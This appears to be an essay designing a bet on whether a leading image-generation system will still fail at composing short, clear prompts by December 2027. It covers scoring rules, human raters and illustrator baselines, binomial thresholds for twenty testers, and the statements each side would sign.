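The referee should reject ambiguous prompts. Chen acknowledges in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that even the top-hat prompt in the 2022 bet was ambiguous, though his raters agreed that the cat should be wearing the hat. In a harder case, from Keleher's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, the model was asked for a silhouette of a spider without its left front leg and removed a different leg. That is probably a real failure, but a silhouette may show the spider from above or below, so the prompt should specify which side of the picture the missing leg belongs on.

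The commitment also needs to limit prompt length, because otherwise a skeptic could win just by writing long prompts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with three to ten elements, where an element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. People judged that the best model got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If the model had the same independent chance of getting each element right, it would get about 38% of whole prompts right, so most of the drop can be explained without any special weakness in combining elements.

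A limit of eight elements per prompt, counting the picture's style, would allow all five prompts from the 2022 bet. It would exclude Marcus's prompt for a stage with five characters, which has at least 13 elements. Marcus would lose a favorite example, but the failures Davis reported came from much shorter prompts.

### Who decides that a picture is wrong

The parties should write each checklist before anyone generates the five images. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) instead had one AI model write the criteria after seeing the picture and another apply them. This helps tailor the criteria but would give either side something to dispute. The benchmark also gave partial credit, so one system scored 50 out of 100 for a "car-shaped mailbox" that didn't look like a car.

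Under this scoring, Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 84.8 on 48 difficult prompts. The same model scored 23.9 out of 100 on 801 other prompts in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which required every hard condition to be met. With partial credit, its score rose to 40.0. The stricter scoring explains only part of the gap, because the *GenOlympiad* prompts were also harder.

The draft uses the strict rule, which suits a claim about putting whole scenes together. It also protects the proponent by requiring the failure to recur. If the system gets a prompt wrong 20% of the time, the chance of at least three wrong images in five is only 6%. That chance rises to 50% if the system gets the prompt wrong half the time, and to 94% if it gets it wrong 80% of the time. The organizer generates new images because the tester chose the prompt after seeing it fail, and that failure may have been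 bad luck.

Human raters are a safer choice than an automatic judge. Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval, an older automatic test, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% when people gave it 93.1%. GenEval was fairly accurate for the models of its time but became too harsh as pictures changed. An automatic judge chosen now could likewise be too harsh by 2027, and the skeptic could win wrongly. *SANEval* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.104 between its automatic scores and human ratings under one way of averaging the ratings. Hu and colleagues' program did better, agreeing with the majority of three people on 95.3% of questions, so the organizer could use a similar program to check for careless ratings.

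Raters should check each element of a picture separately. In Kamath and colleagues' studies, three people agreed unanimously on 85.1% of pictures when asked whether the whole picture matched the prompt, and on 91% in a pilot with a checklist. The prompts differed, so the checklist may not fully explain the gap, but Corneanu et al. (2025), in *Structured Human Assessment of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also found that guided questions increased agreement. A separate question about quality would help raters avoid marking a picture as a mismatch because it is ugly.

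With six prompts from each of 20 testers and five images per prompt, there are at most 600 images and 1,800 ratings. At half a minute per rating, the work takes at most 15 hours.

### Why illustrators take the test

Without a human comparison, the skeptic could win by asking for pictures that hardly anyone can draw. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* (2026), Marcus asked for a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers and found many faults in the result, including a rear derailleur stuck in the back wheel. He admitted that the average person couldn't have drawn it either. Only someone who knows bicycles would notice some of the errors, so those errors also don't fit his 2025 phrase about teenagers.

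Hu and colleagues' prompts raise the same problem. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a chemical structure from its formula. People checked the pictures but didn't draw any, so the low scores don't show how far the models fall short of an illustrator.

The paper *Position* argues that human baselines in AI evaluation are often neither rigorous nor well documented. The parties should therefore specify who the illustrators are and the conditions they work under. They could be nine working illustrators who haven't seen the system's attempts. They would get 20 minutes per sketch and access to reference photographs but, like the system, no feedback. The raters will probably recognize the sketches as human, but they shouldn't know which result would help which side. If every submitted prompt needed three sketches, the illustrators would have 120 hours of work, which is the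 most expensive part of the design. They can save time by drawing only the prompts that the system has failed.

### Twenty testers and a threshold of fourteen

Suppose the skeptic expects 90% of testers to succeed and the proponent expects 40%. If each tester succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least 14 of 20 succeed is

P(14 or more) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

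where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* testers out of 20. The table gives this probability for several thresholds and adds a second pair of expectations, 70% and 60%.

| Successful testers required | *p* = 90% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 70% | *p* = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 24% | 98% | 87% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 6% | 89% | 60% |
| **14** | **99.8%** | **0.6%** | **61%** | **25%** |
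| 16 | 96% | 0.03% | 24% | 5% |
| 18 | 68% | less than 0.01% | 4% | 0.4% |

With the first pair, 14 is an excellent threshold. The chance of a pass is 99.8% if the skeptic's view is correct and 0.6% if the proponent's is. If the proponent's view is correct, there is a 94% chance of 11 or fewer successes and a 5% chance of an inconclusive 12 or 13.

With the second pair, the same test is poor. A pass has a probability of 61% on one view and 25% on the other, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.4, and an onlooker who started at even odds would be at 71% after a pass. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because it shifts the probability of a pass in the same direction on both views. The parties would need about 240 testers to keep each side's risk of losing by bad luck to 5%. It would be better to find another test on which they disagree more.

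The parties should therefore write down their percentages before they negotiate a threshold. Working out what the percentages imply about the system also helps. Suppose a tester has time for 12 prompts, each equally likely to produce a confirmed failure, and ignore the rule about different kinds. For 90% of testers to find three failures, the system must fail about 38% of the prompts, and for 40% of testers to find three, it must fail about 19%. So this proponent isn't predicting a nearly perfect system. If the system failed only 5% of the prompts, about 2% of testers would find three failures.

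Current results slightly favor the skeptic, since the best image model Hu and colleagues tested failed three quarters of their prompts. But they designed those prompts to be hard, and OpenAI's models have been improving on them, with scores rising from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. The 99.8% accounts only for chance in the sampling, so a skeptic who isn't sure about the 90% should be less than 99.8% confident of winning.

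### A separate test of the explanation

Even if all 20 testers succeed, the hunt can't show why the system fails. Marcus has long argued that unusual phrases require more than statistical matching, which suggests a second test. Someone writes 200 prompts for ordinary scenes, such as an astronaut riding a horse, and 200 for unusual scenes with the same number of elements, such as a horse riding an astronaut. The system draws each once. The skeptic might predict 90% accuracy on the ordinary set and 80% on the unusual one.

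The number of prompts comes from a standard formula. The parties accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). These choices contribute the values 1.96 and 0.84:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

That is about 200 prompts in each set. With 50 in each, they would miss a real ten-point difference about 70% of the time. Telling 90% from 85% would take nearly 700 in each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the last part of the formula.

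With 200 prompts per set, the parties can count an observed gap of seven points or more as support for the skeptic's explanation. Illustrators should draw 40 of the unusual prompts, chosen at random, to confirm that people can draw them.

### What each side signs

The statements have to be modest enough for the loser to sign in advance and definite enough to cost something.

If 14 or more testers succeed, this statement applies: "In December 2027, people could still easily find short, clear descriptions that a leading image system usually drew wrongly and illustrators drew correctly. The proponent will stop citing success on well-known prompts as evidence that such systems reliably compose what people describe. The skeptic will not claim that this result shows the failures are permanent."

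*If 11 or fewer succeed,* "the prediction that such failures would still be easy to find was false for this system. The skeptic will say so whenever she repeats or revises the prediction, and will not present a few chosen failures as evidence that such systems cannot compose. The proponent will not claim that the system never fails or that it understands as people do."

*If 12 or 13 succeed, or the referee cancels the test:* "This test did not settle the prediction, and neither side will cite it as support. We will publish every prompt and image. We will repeat the test once, within three months, with new testers and the same version of the system. If the second test is also inconclusive, we will report that and stop."

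For the second test, both would add: "A gap of at least seven points supports the view that this system depends on familiar combinations. A smaller gap does not support it, though it doesn't rule out a small effect."

### Attacking the design

The weakest word in the prediction is still "easy". Marcus has collected failures of this sort for years, so an hour of his searching isn't equivalent to an hour of a stranger's. The skeptic will probably win if she recruits 20 people like him, and the proponent will probably win if he recruits 20 people who have never used an image generator. The parties can recruit adults who have used one occasionally but don't work in AI, give them a two-page guide written by the skeptic and half an hour's practice on another system, and pay a bonus for each confirmed failure to motivate them. Five experts chosen by the skeptic could take the same test without counting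 toward the 14. If the experts succeed and the others don't, failures exist but aren't easy to find.

Testers may also succeed or fail together, which would make the calculated 99.8% and 0.6% misleading. In 2025 Marcus found that Imagen 4 was dreadful at drawing watches set to any time other than 10:10, the usual time in advertisements. A flaw like that could give all 20 testers three failures each. Requiring different kinds of failure prevents this problem, but testers who read the same guide will still have similar ideas. The report should list the distinct weaknesses they found as well as the number of successful testers.

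Refusals can help either side. A tester might write a prompt that seems to violate the system's rules, and the proponent might name a system that refuses anything odd. A refusal should count neither as a failure nor as a correct picture, and the tester should get a replacement prompt. If the system refuses more than 10% of submitted prompts, the organizer reruns the whole test on the reserve.

A developer could update the system halfway through the test. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page offers a version dated April 21, 2026, which customers can lock in so that its behavior stays consistent. A general name like "latest" is not enough. According to OpenAI's *chatgpt-image-latest* page, that name refers to the version previously used in ChatGPT. If a company offers only a changing app, the proponent has to choose another system. The organizer should finish all the images within two days, and start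 again with the reserve if the developer withdraws the version.

The harness is harder to specify fairly. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite their prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. GPT-6 Astra drew by writing code for a web page and scored 40.5, though its pictures looked worse. The draft permits both methods because the prediction is about what people will find when they use the best systems. But a skeptic who attributes the failures to the image model alone could reasonably object that another program did the composing. Where the developer allows it, the organizer can also run the submitted prompts without rewriting or code, and report the difference without letting it change the result.

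Corrections from a user are different for this claim, because a person who points out the missing wheel has done part of the system's work. Davis's procedure did allow for step-by-step refinement, and eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* describes how people now work this way. Marcus makes a similar distinction between coaxing a picture out of a system and being able to count on it.

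Marcus and Davis had published all six kinds of failure by July 2025, so developers can train on them long before the test. ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained it for that image or built a better model overall. The testers will write new prompts, but these will still test published kinds of failure, such as rabbits with extra ears. The skeptic can therefore write down two more kinds now, publish only the hash, and reveal them to the testers on the day. If the system does well on the six public kinds and badly on the two secret ones, that is evidence of narrow training. If it does equally well on both, the skeptic can't plausibly call its success a collection of patches, although very broad training might still have covered her secret kinds by chance.

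Whatever the amendments, both sides can still explain the result in terms of understanding. If most testers succeed, the proponent can say that the system understood the words but lost track of them while drawing. If few succeed, the skeptic can say that it has learned to match more patterns. Alexander would agree about the patterns, because he thinks that what we call real understanding in people is sufficiently deep pattern-matching. They would then disagree about a definition, which counting successful testers cannot settle. The signed statements therefore mention understanding only to forbid an exaggerated claim.
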